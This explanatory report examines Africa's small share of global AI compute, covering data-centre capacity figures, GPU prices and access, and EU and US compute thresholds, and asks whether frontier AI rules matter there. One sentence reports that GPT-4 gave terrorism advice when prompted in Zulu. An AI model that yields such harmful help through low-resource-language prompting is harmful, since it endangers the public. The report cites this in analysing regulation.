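# Compute scarcity in Africa and whether frontier AI regulation is irrelevant there

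## What compute is, and why its absence is taken to make frontier rules irrelevant

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union and California both have such laws. Policymakers disagree on whether these laws matter to African countries. Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people (MIT Kuo Sharper Center), or between 1.4 and 1.5 billion. African firms, ministries and individuals use frontier models from abroad, but no African company trains one. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of African governments' speeches and AI strategies, describes the continent as largely a consumer of frontier systems. A common explanation is the shortage of compute, the processing power that AI models need. The market analyst Guy Zibi puts Africa's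 share of the world's AI compute at roughly 0.2 per cent (quoted in Okonji, *Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute Capacity*).

Many people conclude from this that frontier rules are irrelevant to Africa. Testing that conclusion requires distinguishing who trains a model, who offers it and who uses it, because much depends on these roles and they are often filled by different parties in different countries.

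### Compute and models

"Compute" can mean equipment: the chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. It can also mean the amount of calculation a task takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, a chip's operations per second are the car's speed. A developer can reach the same total with a few chips over a long time or many chips over a short time.

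In practice, a frontier training run needs many chips working at once. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific review on the legal blog Inside Privacy. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of a high-end AI chip, would take some 3,200 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips running continuously at that rate would take just under four months.

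Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them to draw computer graphics, which requires many small calculations at once, as does training an AI model.

A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the developer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it picks up patterns in the data. Most training compute goes into pre-training on broad data. Fine-tuning, which later adapts the model to a particular task or language, takes far less. Inference is any use of the model after training, such as when someone types a question and the model produces an answer. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a model with hundreds of millions of users can use more compute for inference over its lifetime than it did for training.

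Training and inference can also happen in different places. A developer trains a model in one cluster and copies the finished weights to data centres elsewhere, and a phone in Kampala needs only a connection to one of them. A country with almost no compute of its own can therefore use frontier models heavily, often from distant servers. Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026) reports that Google's public list of locations for its own AI chips contains none in Africa, and that many African businesses send data abroad to reach the fastest hardware, which adds delay, transit fees and compliance work.

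A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for "particularly capable general-purpose AI". *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses it for systems that break new ground in what is technically possible. A company's lawyers could not tell from either definition whether a given model qualifies, which is one reason legislators use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in FLOP, above which extra duties begin.

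African developers build AI other than frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* points to language-model developers and health-technology companies working from local data, but says they are unlikely to outscale American or Chinese platforms because compute and capital are elsewhere. A separate article from the MIT Kuo Sharper Center treats judging Africa's readiness by the American and Chinese frontier race as a category mistake, since a crop-disease classifier and GPT-4 are both "AI" but have little in common in data needs or cost. That is a fair point about development, but it leaves open what should happen when systems like GPT-4 reach African markets.

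Frontier developers keep many of their models closed, which means the weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own hardware and modify them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. This matters to regulators because a developer can change a closed model or cut off a user at any time, but can't do either once someone in Accra has downloaded an open-weight model.

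Lawyers also distinguish between providers and deployers. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. *Recital 13* defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a lender in Nairobi buys a credit-scoring product that a software house in Lagos built on an American model, the American company is the provider of the model, the software house is the provider of the system, and the lender is the deployer. An applicant who asks a chatbot at home how to improve a credit score is neither a provider nor a deployer, because the use is personal.

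### Rules on models and rules on uses

Frontier laws mainly regulate the American company in that chain. They commonly require the developer to publish a safety framework, which commits it in advance to particular measures if a model reaches particular abilities. For instance, the company might commit to holding back a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon in tests until it has working safeguards. A second duty is testing. *Article 55* of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. Security matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's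 monitoring and strip out its safeguards.

The European law also has a lower tier of duties for all providers of general-purpose models. They must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Only providers of the most advanced models have heavier duties.

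California's law, SB 53, requires less. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch" and centred on transparency, with the fullest duties for developers that both use extraordinary amounts of compute and earn more than $500 million a year. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law requires a published framework, a public report before the release of each new frontier model, and assessments of catastrophic risks and reports of critical safety incidents, both filed with the state's emergency services office. It also protects certain employees who act as whistleblowers.

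Rules on uses start from a decision or service that can hurt someone, such as a loan refusal or the rejection of a job applicant. They bind the organisation that makes the decision, and sometimes also the firm that sold it the software. A typical rule obliges a lender to tell applicants that software scored them, or to let a human review the result. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, contrasts American state bills on frontier models with bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making. The AI Act contains both kinds of rule, with separate duties for high-risk uses that include hiring and credit scoring. Rules on uses apply regardless of how much compute a system needs. A simple statistical formula on an office computer can discriminate against borrowers, and a lending rule applies to it just as it applies to a product built on a frontier model, so nobody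 argues that a shortage of GPUs makes lending rules pointless in Kenya.

Rules for AI developers and rules for companies that use their models each address some problems that the other cannot. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, note that users can more easily trick language models into giving harmful answers in languages with little training data, and that OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. If a South African bank had built a product on GPT-4, the product would have had the same weakness. The bank could have added a filter, but only OpenAI could have retrained the model. Conversely, testing at a laboratory in California will not reveal that a particular lender is giving a sound model bad income data.

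Some cases fall between the two. Segun and colleagues report that OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that was using ChatGPT to generate comments to try to influence Ghana's presidential election. Ghana could punish the organisation under a rule on campaigning, but somebody would first have to find it, and the evidence was in OpenAI's records. Yet an incident-reporting duty like California's, which focuses on catastrophic risk, would be unlikely to cover something this small.

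### The irrelevance argument

Those who consider frontier rules irrelevant in Africa argue that the rules bind companies that train frontier models, that no such company trains one there, and that scarce compute makes it unlikely that one soon will. They conclude that an African country that adopted such rules would regulate nobody, and that it should devote its limited capacity to the uses of AI that it can see.

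Writers often conflate the claim that frontier rules are irrelevant with the complaint that regulation is premature. The policy paper *Rethinking AI Regulations in Africa Part 1* (2024) argues that current rules suit developed countries with mature AI industries and would hinder growth in Africa. Tech Policy Press' *Why Hasty AI Regulation Could Hurt Africa* warns that hasty rules would worsen a start already slowed by a lack of computers. Both argue that regulation would do harm, which fits poorly with the claim that the rules would apply to no one. A rule that binds no African firm can hold African firms back only indirectly, for example if a foreign developer withdraws its product from a country that requires extra paperwork.

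Governments seldom state the irrelevance argument outright. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. Every strategy heavily emphasized development. When the documents discussed safety, they focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and gave little attention to the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems. This is consistent with a belief that frontier rules are irrelevant, but a ministry with only a few officials working on AI might also give those risks little attention without having any view on the rules.

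*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, says that a version of the same reasoning might appeal to policymakers in rich countries. On this view, a small group of countries produces most cutting-edge AI, so only that group needs to coordinate. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) call the countries outside that group "apparent bystanders" in the title of their paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*

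Nobody trains frontier models in Africa today, but it is doubtful that this makes frontier rules irrelevant there. The answer depends on several questions, including how large the compute gap is and what triggers the rules. If an African data centre could cross a legal threshold within a few years, the argument would no longer hold. SB 53 covers a company that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, whereas the European definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the market. A rule of the European type can therefore apply in a country that has no GPUs.

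How the models arrive also matters, because a regulator can contact a developer that sells subscriptions directly but may have no one to contact about a downloaded copy. European duties might make a model safer for everyone, which could spare African states the expense of regulating it themselves. But Article 55 speaks of systemic risks "at Union level", meaning the European Union, and a company can satisfy it without a single test in Hausa. Rules also achieve little if no one can enforce them. Gibson (2026), in *AI governance in Africa must reflect the continent’s realities*, reports the view of the telecoms group Vodacom that companies are deploying AI across Africa faster than some countries can introduce rules for it. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8 per cent of the African states in one assessment showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

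The answers will differ from country to country. Africa has 54 states by the United Nations' count and 55 by the African Union's, which includes the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic, the government that claims Western Sahara. Most of the evidence on AI in Africa comes from South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt, Morocco and Rwanda, and these countries also differ from one another. Iluobe and Selvan, for example, rate the attention to safety as high in the Nigerian and Moroccan strategies and low in the Egyptian one. The large majority of African states have no AI strategy. In South Sudan, Burundi and the Central African Republic, fewer than 13 per cent of people are online, according to Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, so findings about a bank in Johannesburg may not apply there.

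## How much AI compute Africa has, and why so little

No one publishes a full count of the AI chips in Africa. Policymakers usually quote data-centre capacity instead, which is the electrical power available to computers, measured in megawatts (MW). Most of that power runs websites, banking systems and file storage rather than AI. Estimates of African capacity range from 360 MW to 1,170 MW, partly because analysts count different buildings at different stages of construction.

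### What the capacity figures count

The most common figure for Africa's share of world data centre capacity, 0.6 per cent, comes from a 2026 report by the Africa Data Centres Association (ADCA), a trade body. *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the ADCA counted 360 MW active, 238 MW under construction and 656 MW in the pipeline. According to Algerian Radio's *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (2026), the 360 MW is IT load, the power for the computers themselves, excluding cooling and lighting.

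If 360 MW is 0.6 per cent of the world total, that total must be about 60 GW. But Mzekandaba's article gives global active capacity as 5.5 GW, which would make 360 MW 6.5 per cent. The 5.5 GW cannot be a world total, because the same article says that the United States hosts about 45 per cent of the world's data centres. That would give the country about 2.5 GW, yet *The megawatt and the token* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes a single American campus of 1.2 GW. The 5.5 GW may cover only some markets or operators, but Mzekandaba does not explain it.

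The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, gives higher figures for capacity and share. Obinna Isiadinso, who leads its data-centre investments, put Africa's capacity at about 500 MW, or one per cent of the world total, in a talk covered by The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power*. That implies a world total of 50 GW, but the newspaper's own check found 122 GW, which would make Africa's share 0.4 per cent.

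Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics puts live capacity at 500 to 600 MW, according to Okonji. The definitions in Xalam Analytics' *The State of African Digital Infrastructure* (2025) may explain why this exceeds ADCA's count. Xalam counts space that is ready to lease as well as space in use, and it includes data centres that the largest cloud companies built for themselves. It leaves out "captive" sites, such as a bank's own server rooms.

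Mordor Intelligence's commercial market study, *Africa Data Center* (2026), gives a capacity of 1,170 MW for 2025, more than three times ADCA's figure. Much of the difference could come from counting data halls that are built but not yet in use. Operators build in phases, and *Africa's Data Centre Capacity Lags Global Growth Despite Surge in Investment* (Wolfenden, 2026), citing the ADCA study, reports that only about a third of built capacity outside South Africa is live or fully fitted out.

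| Estimate | Reported by | African capacity | Share stated | World total this implies | Share if the world has 122 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADCA | Mzekandaba | 360 MW | 0.6% | 60 GW | 0.3% |
| IFC | The Guardian Nigeria | about 500 MW | 1% | 50 GW | 0.4% |
| Xalam Analytics | Okonji | 500–600 MW | under 1% | over 50–60 GW | 0.4–0.5% |
| Mordor Intelligence | Mordor Intelligence | 1,170 MW | none | – | 1.0% |

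Estimates of the world total differ by more than a factor of two, so "one per cent" can mean very different amounts. IntelliNews' *Africa’s data centre boom triggers shift in power investment priorities* also puts Africa's share at one per cent, and forecasts growth of 9 per cent a year to almost 2 GW in 2030. That implies about 1.2 GW in 2024, more than double the IFC's figure. Even the highest African count divided by the lowest world total gives 2.3 per cent, far below the continent's share of the world's people.

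Most African countries have far less than these totals suggest. Xalam Analytics estimates that South Africa has 70 per cent of the continent's live load, about 350 MW. Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Egypt together have 36 per cent of Africa's population but 15 per cent of the load. All of East Africa has about 30 MW, according to an industry estimate in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026).

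Zibi's estimate that Africa has 0.2 per cent of the world's AI compute does not measure electrical capacity. Nor does a second estimate, that Africa accounts for 0.3 per cent of the world's use of public cloud services, which are computers that customers rent over the internet. Okonji gives no method for either, so they are best treated as an informed analyst's rough estimates. Africa's share of AI compute is plausibly lower than its share of data-centre power, because traditional buildings cannot power or cool racks of modern GPUs without a redesign. An ordinary rack of business servers draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while a rack of modern GPUs can need 60 to 120, according to *The 0.6% Reality Check*, a page by the Nigerian data-centre operator Rack Centre.

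### The research machines

Public research computers are easier to count than commercial ones. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Train*, built the Africa AI Compute Tracker, an online map of machines that AI developers could use. They gathered published data from manufacturers, universities, governments and companies, and included systems capable of more than 0.2 petaFLOPS (2 × 10^14 operations a second). The map shows the best type of GPU and the highest capacity in each country, and anyone can report a missing machine through a public form.

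The map shows Africa in September 2025, when the continent had up to 35 supercomputers in 11 countries. Most of them relied on ordinary processors and did traditional scientific work such as weather forecasting. Manouan and colleagues list five installations alongside three standard servers from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. Each server is a single unit with eight GPUs.

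| System | GPUs | Listed speed (petaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, DGX A100 (2020) | 8 A100 | 5.0 |
| Morocco, Toubkal (2020) | none at first; about 32 since added | 3.15 |
| South Africa, Lengau (2016) | 36 V100 | 1.03 |
| Senegal, Taouey (2019) | 48 V100 | 0.54 |
| Côte d'Ivoire, unnamed (2018) | 24 K80 | 0.32 |
| One Nvidia DGX H100 server (2023) | 8 H100 | 32 |
| One Nvidia DGX B200 server (2024) | 8 B200 | 72–144 |
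| One Nvidia DGX B300 server (2025) | 8 B300 | 72–144 |

On these figures, all five African installations together have less than a third of the speed of one H100 server. This understates their relative speed, because most of the African figures are for calculations on 64-bit numbers, while Nvidia's figures for its newer servers are for shorter numbers. Supercomputer rankings test 64-bit calculations, which scientific simulations need. AI training can use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and the same chip can process many more of these each second.

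Manouan and colleagues credit an older Nvidia server, the DGX-2, with 2 petaFLOPS from its sixteen V100 chips. Senegal's machine, Taouey, has 48 of the same chips, so at that rate it would reach 6 petaFLOPS, eleven times its listed speed. The Ivorian machine is listed at 323 teraFLOPS (thousandths of a petaFLOPS), but its 24 K80 chips would total only 134 at the 5.6 teraFLOPS the paper gives for each.

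Toubkal, the only African machine on the November 2024 list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, is also recorded as it was before its upgrades. Its host, Mohammed VI Polytechnic University, added about 20 A100s in 2022 and 12 H100s in 2025. Manouan and colleagues think these additions may have raised its capacity to about 60 petaFLOPS, slightly less than that of two H100 servers.

Even with these corrections, the machines are very small. They have about 148 GPUs between them, while Meta had 350,000 H100s in 2024, according to industry figures that Manouan and colleagues reproduce. Many of the African chips are also old. The V100 and K80 lack the hardware needed for flash attention, a common technique for running language models faster and with less memory. A team in Dakar may therefore be unable to run current software without modifying it, whatever the machine's nominal speed.

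Manouan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out planned machines, unpublished private systems and chips from companies other than Nvidia, so their tracker is a minimum count of research computing. It largely omits commercial operators' clusters and so cannot confirm or refute Zibi's figure of 0.2 per cent.

### Who can get time on a GPU

An engineer in Lagos can use a GPU elsewhere by renting it from a cloud company. The best-known evidence on access is Tsado and Lee's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (2024), which analysed compute use among 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, a platform that hosts data-science competitions. One per cent had GPUs in their offices. Another 4 per cent paid for cloud GPUs, typically with donated credits or venture capital, and most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month. The remaining 95 per cent used laptops without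 GPUs, or Google Colab, a free service that limits how long users can run a GPU.

Others, including Manouan and colleagues, cite this as a finding of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), but UNDP published it as a guest post by Lee and Tsado. Lee founded Zindi, and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which has worked on plans to install subsidised GPUs in Africa. They do not say when they collected the data or how they established what each member used. The 5 per cent is a reasonable guide to Zindi's members but a weak one to Africa's AI workforce as a whole, because many people join competitions to learn, while an engineer with access to a telecoms company's GPUs has less reason to take part. Many amateur data scientists in Europe also use free services, so without a similar survey elsewhere it is hard to tell how far the result is specific to Africa.

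Tsado and Lee's example of what $1,000 buys also looks too pessimistic. They equate it to about two hours a day on an A100, or about $17 an hour. Manouan and colleagues give a range of $7 to $40 an hour for a server with eight A100s, so Tsado and Lee seem to have used the price of a whole server. A single chip could run for much longer on the same budget.

The Africa Green Compute Coalition, a UNDP-led initiative, has estimated demand instead. In interim findings summarised by Manouan and colleagues, it reports a need for 7 million GPU hours to train models and an investment opportunity of $150 million. If the 7 million hours are one year's demand, only 800 GPUs running continuously would meet it, and a site with 2,000 could do the work in five months. But the estimate covers only training, and it may miss researchers who have never been able to afford a GPU. It may therefore reflect what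 Africans can pay for now more than what they would do with cheaper machines.

### Electricity and capital

ADCA considers electricity the main obstacle to new data centres in Africa, ahead of internet cables. Sub-Saharan African countries have an average of 87 blackouts a year, against one in North America, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*. Data centres have to keep running through blackouts, so operators buy generators, batteries and fuel. The generators can take 18 months to arrive, according to *Africa Holds Just 0.6% Global Data Centre Capacity* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026). The average African site also draws 1.67 MW for every megawatt that reaches its computers, against 1.58 MW worldwide, according to ADCA figures cited by Rack Centre. It therefore uses about 6 per cent more electricity for the same computing.

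The size of AI sites is a bigger problem than this inefficiency. In South Africa, a conventional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW and a new AI-focused one draws 100 MW or more, according to Baker McKenzie. Rwanda has about 406 MW of generating capacity, so a 100 MW site would take about a quarter of it.

Power cannot be the whole explanation, though, because African operators have unfilled space. Achireko writes in *Are Africa's power grids ready for the AI data centre boom?* that data-centre demand has not yet overwhelmed African grids. Wolfenden links unused capacity outside South Africa to expensive internet access, slow cloud adoption, skills shortages and unreliable power. Baker McKenzie relays a view from ADCA and the World Economic Forum that the real constraint is a combination of GPU prices, power costs and uncertain demand. It seems likely that electricity limits very large AI campuses,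 while a lack of paying customers does more to limit ordinary sites.

Slow demand is particularly damaging when capital is expensive. Xalam Analytics estimates, partly from informal remarks by investors, that investors in African digital infrastructure generally want an annual return of 15 to 25 per cent, against 12 to 18 per cent for data centres worldwide. A standard data centre costs about $11.3 million per megawatt, and equipping one for AI can add $15 million to $25 million. Aimuengheuwa reports that an African site may take up to eight years to reach 85 per cent occupancy. At a required return of 15 per cent a year, a dollar of income eight years away is worth 33 cents today. At 25 per cent, it is worth 17 cents. A project that would be profitable in Frankfurt can therefore fail in Abidjan, even if both eventually earn the same rent.

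Some of that extra return may be unnecessary. Baker McKenzie reports an argument that financiers charge more for African risk than the continent's record of defaults justifies. If so, public guarantees could lower the cost of building, but they would also shift losses to taxpayers when projects failed. Kenya's government faced this trade-off over its largest project.

### Prices, payment and distance

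Renting an Nvidia H100 in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, roughly 85 per cent above the global average of $7.32. Sarah Rees, whose company tracks cloud prices, gives these figures in allAfrica and attributes the difference to limited supply and high energy costs.

Electricity can explain only a small part of the price gap. Rees says that a training GPU can draw 1.2 kilowatts, which becomes about 2 kilowatts with the cooling and other overheads of an average African site. Even at 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, a very high tariff, the power would cost about one dollar an hour, while the price gap is more than six dollars. Baker McKenzie argues that the price of electricity sets a large part of the price of AI, but for rented GPUs, scarcity and the cost of capital probably matter more. Unreliable power still affects prices indirectly, because operators earn nothing from a chip during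 a blackout.

African developers can often avoid the local price by renting abroad. Manouan and colleagues found H100s on long reservations for about $2.20 an hour in September 2025, less than a fifth of the African price. For a team of four that needs eight GPUs, they estimate that owning an H100 server would cost $800,000 to $1 million over three years, including staff and power, while renting one would cost $103,000 to $600,000 a year. They conclude that most teams should rent, but this holds only at the cheaper end of their range. At $13.55 per chip per hour and the same rate of use, renting would cost about $2 million over three years, twice the cost of owning. Their advice therefore tends to send African work to foreign data centres. This is sensible for the team but reduces the demand that would justify building data centres in Africa.

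Global cloud companies mostly charge in dollars. When the naira or the cedi loses half its value against the dollar, a Nigerian or Ghanaian company pays twice as much in its own currency for the same hour of computing. Manouan and colleagues point to frequent devaluations in both countries. A start-up that earns naira cannot easily pass such an increase on to its customers, and may avoid the long reservations that bring the lowest prices.

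Payment itself can be an obstacle. Cloud companies generally require an international bank card, and only 4.2 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021, according to World Bank data cited by Manouan and colleagues. Many Africans pay by mobile money, using accounts linked to their phone numbers, but cloud providers barely support it, apart from a few local companies such as ST Digital. This shuts out students and small businesses more than banks or ministries. Accepting mobile money would let more people use existing GPUs.

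Distance from data centres matters less than much of the discussion suggests. Manouan and colleagues cite measurements from 2022 in which a round trip for data between African users and the nearest Amazon or Microsoft cloud region (a cluster of data centres in one area) took 74 to 84 milliseconds, against 12 to 15 milliseconds in Europe and North America. A delay of 80 milliseconds is irrelevant to a training run lasting weeks, and few people would notice it in a written answer that takes several seconds to appear. It matters more in spoken conversation, where pauses accumulate, and voice services are important for people who read little or speak languages without much written material.

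A nearby cloud region may also lack suitable AI chips. Amazon has a region in Cape Town and Microsoft lists two in South Africa, but Newzroom dot Africa notes that Amazon keeps its largest GPU fleets elsewhere and that Microsoft customers must check which AI hardware each region offers. Manouan and colleagues describe the availability of the newest GPUs in South African cloud regions as limited, poorly documented or perhaps nonexistent. Tsado and Lee say that African researchers using donated credits rarely get newer GPUs either, and typically wait until users in the country that hosts the chips have finished with them.

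Many explanations of the shortage cite American export rules, but one common account is out of date. Manouan and colleagues describe tiers that placed most African countries in groups with restricted access to advanced US-designed chips. The Biden administration issued those tiers in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing them, before companies had to comply. The US government has revised its chip controls several times since then, mainly over sales to China, and some chips or destinations may still require a licence. It is unclear how much this now affects African buyers. But accounts of the stalled project in Kenya cite power and financial guarantees as the causes, and Cassava Technologies, a pan-African technology group, has obtained the GPUs for its first site.

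### What companies and governments are building

Cassava's site in Cape Town is the clearest example of progress. *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026) reports that the company recently launched an "AI factory" there with 2,000 GPUs. That is more than thirteen times as many as in the five research installations on the tracker's list, but only a sixth of Cassava's plan, which Manouan and colleagues describe as up to 12,000 GPUs in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco, at a cost of about $720 million. Boyd Chislett, an executive at the company, told a Cape Town conference in November 2026 that the first site was "not enough". He said that 40,000 GPUs would need over 100 MW. At that rate, about 2.5 kW per GPU, the full 12,000-GPU plan would need about 30 MW.

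The largest project in Kenya has stalled. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion investment in a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria. They planned to start with 100 MW and expand to one gigawatt. allAfrica reported in June 2026 that the project "did not proceed". Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) called it suspended in August, and *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) described it as stalled in September. Microsoft may yet revive the project, but it currently adds nothing to African capacity.

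Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the government's investment agency, has given the fullest explanation. Okoth said that the project would have consumed more than half the country's power. But by Okoth's own numbers, Kenya produces around 3,000 MW and uses about 2,400 MW at peak, so the full gigawatt would have taken a third of production and the first phase only about 3 per cent. Electricity was therefore more of an obstacle to the expansion than to the first phase. Okoth said the main problem was who would bear the risk. G42 reportedly wanted the government to guarantee the full expansion, which would have left Kenyan taxpayers liable if a private investment failed. The government instead offered cheaper off-peak tariffs and easier private power purchases.

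Another developer, the Greek company Amaco Energy Group, proposes to avoid the Kenyan grid altogether by building a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa with its own power supply (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). Construction has not begun, so the project does not yet add to Africa's compute.

Uganda's Aeonian project is based on a similar idea. Synectics Technologies and the French equipment maker Schneider Electric plan a 100 MW site beside the 600 MW Karuma hydropower station. Manouan and colleagues list a first phase with a 15 MW AI module and a 10 MW supercomputer, due in the second half of 2026, and full capacity a year later. The first phase would nearly double the estimated load of all East African data centres. The developers say the supercomputer will use Nvidia's recent GB300 chips. These are the developers' targets, and Kenya's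 experience is a reason not to count this capacity in any total until the machines are working.

Governments have made the largest funding promise. In April 2025, African states adopted a declaration in Kigali that commits $60 billion to AI in Africa through a planned Africa AI Fund. Aimuengheuwa reports the commitment and the creation of a council to pursue it, but does not mention any money raised. Xalam Analytics estimates that data-centre companies in Africa spent nearly $2.6 billion on construction over five years. The planned fund would be about 23 times that amount, but it is meant for AI in general, not only compute.

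### Why the share may not rise

ADCA expects African capacity to reach about 1.2 GW by 2030, roughly three and a half times today's 360 MW, if developers complete every project under way or planned. Wolfenden reports a forecast that world capacity will quadruple over the same period. ADCA's figures imply a world total of 60 GW today, so the total would reach 240 GW and Africa's share would slip from 0.6 to about 0.5 per cent. If developers finished only the projects already under construction, Africa's share would fall to about 0.25 per cent.

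Other forecasts are more optimistic. Arizton's *Africa Existing & Upcoming Data Center Portfolio* lists 2.46 GW of upcoming African capacity, nearly three times the 894 MW that ADCA lists as under construction or planned. Baker McKenzie says that recent announcements could take South Africa alone past 1.2 GW. McKinsey's *Building data centers for Africa's unique market dynamics* forecasts that demand in the leading African markets will reach 1.5 to 2.2 GW by 2030, 3.5 to 5.5 times its current level. If capacity met the top of that range, Africa would have 0.9 per cent of the 240 GW forecast worldwide. The global forecast could also be too high. If global capacity only doubled, completing ADCA's full pipeline would bring Africa's share to about one per cent.

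Announcements are a poor guide to any of these outcomes. Xalam counts a project as "pipeline" if its developer has announced it, and perhaps secured land or power, but has not begun building. Achireko warns African energy planners that not every announced data centre will be built, and that a utility that builds for all of them could be left with power stations it cannot pay for. Projects elsewhere can fail too, but their backers are much richer. Baker McKenzie reports that the five largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend about three-quarters more in 2026. Xalam estimates investment in new data centres in sub-Saharan Africa at $6 billion by the end of the decade.

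Africa's share of AI compute could fall even if its share of data-centre power holds steady. McKinsey estimates, as cited by Aimuengheuwa, that AI could triple world demand for data-centre capacity by 2030 and account for 70 per cent of the increase. From a base of 60 GW, that would mean about 84 GW of new capacity for AI. Africa would need to add about 170 MW for AI to get 0.2 per cent of that, enough for about 67,000 GPUs at Chislett's figure of 2.5 kilowatts each. Cassava's entire plan and the whole Aeonian site would together provide at most 130 MW.

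## How compute thresholds work, and what African machines could train

In theory, Cassava's 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town could train a model past the lower of two European compute thresholds in a day and a half, and past the higher one in five months. They cannot yet reach the American thresholds.

### The thresholds in law

The best-known threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that has "high-impact capabilities", which subjects its provider to heavier duties for systemic risk. A lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Act defines these only in words, as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate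 text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

Neither European threshold is conclusive. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be. A provider whose model passes 10^25 may argue that it is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026, a few days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

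California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the higher European one. Every developer of a model above it must publish a report covering, among other things, the model's intended uses and supported languages, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, mainly concerning catastrophic risk. SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also combines 10^26 FLOP with a $500 million revenue test.

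| Law | Training compute | What the threshold decides | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | over 10^23 FLOP | whether a model is probably general-purpose | none |
| EU AI Act | over 10^25 FLOP | whether the law presumes systemic risk | none |
| California, SB 53 | over 10^26 FLOP | whether a model is a frontier model | over $500 million for the fullest duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | over 10^26 FLOP | whether a model is a frontier model | over $500 million for the main duties |

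### Why lawmakers chose compute

The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. Lawmakers wanted to single out models that might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Nobody can measure that ability directly until the model exists, so lawmakers had few numbers other than compute to work with.

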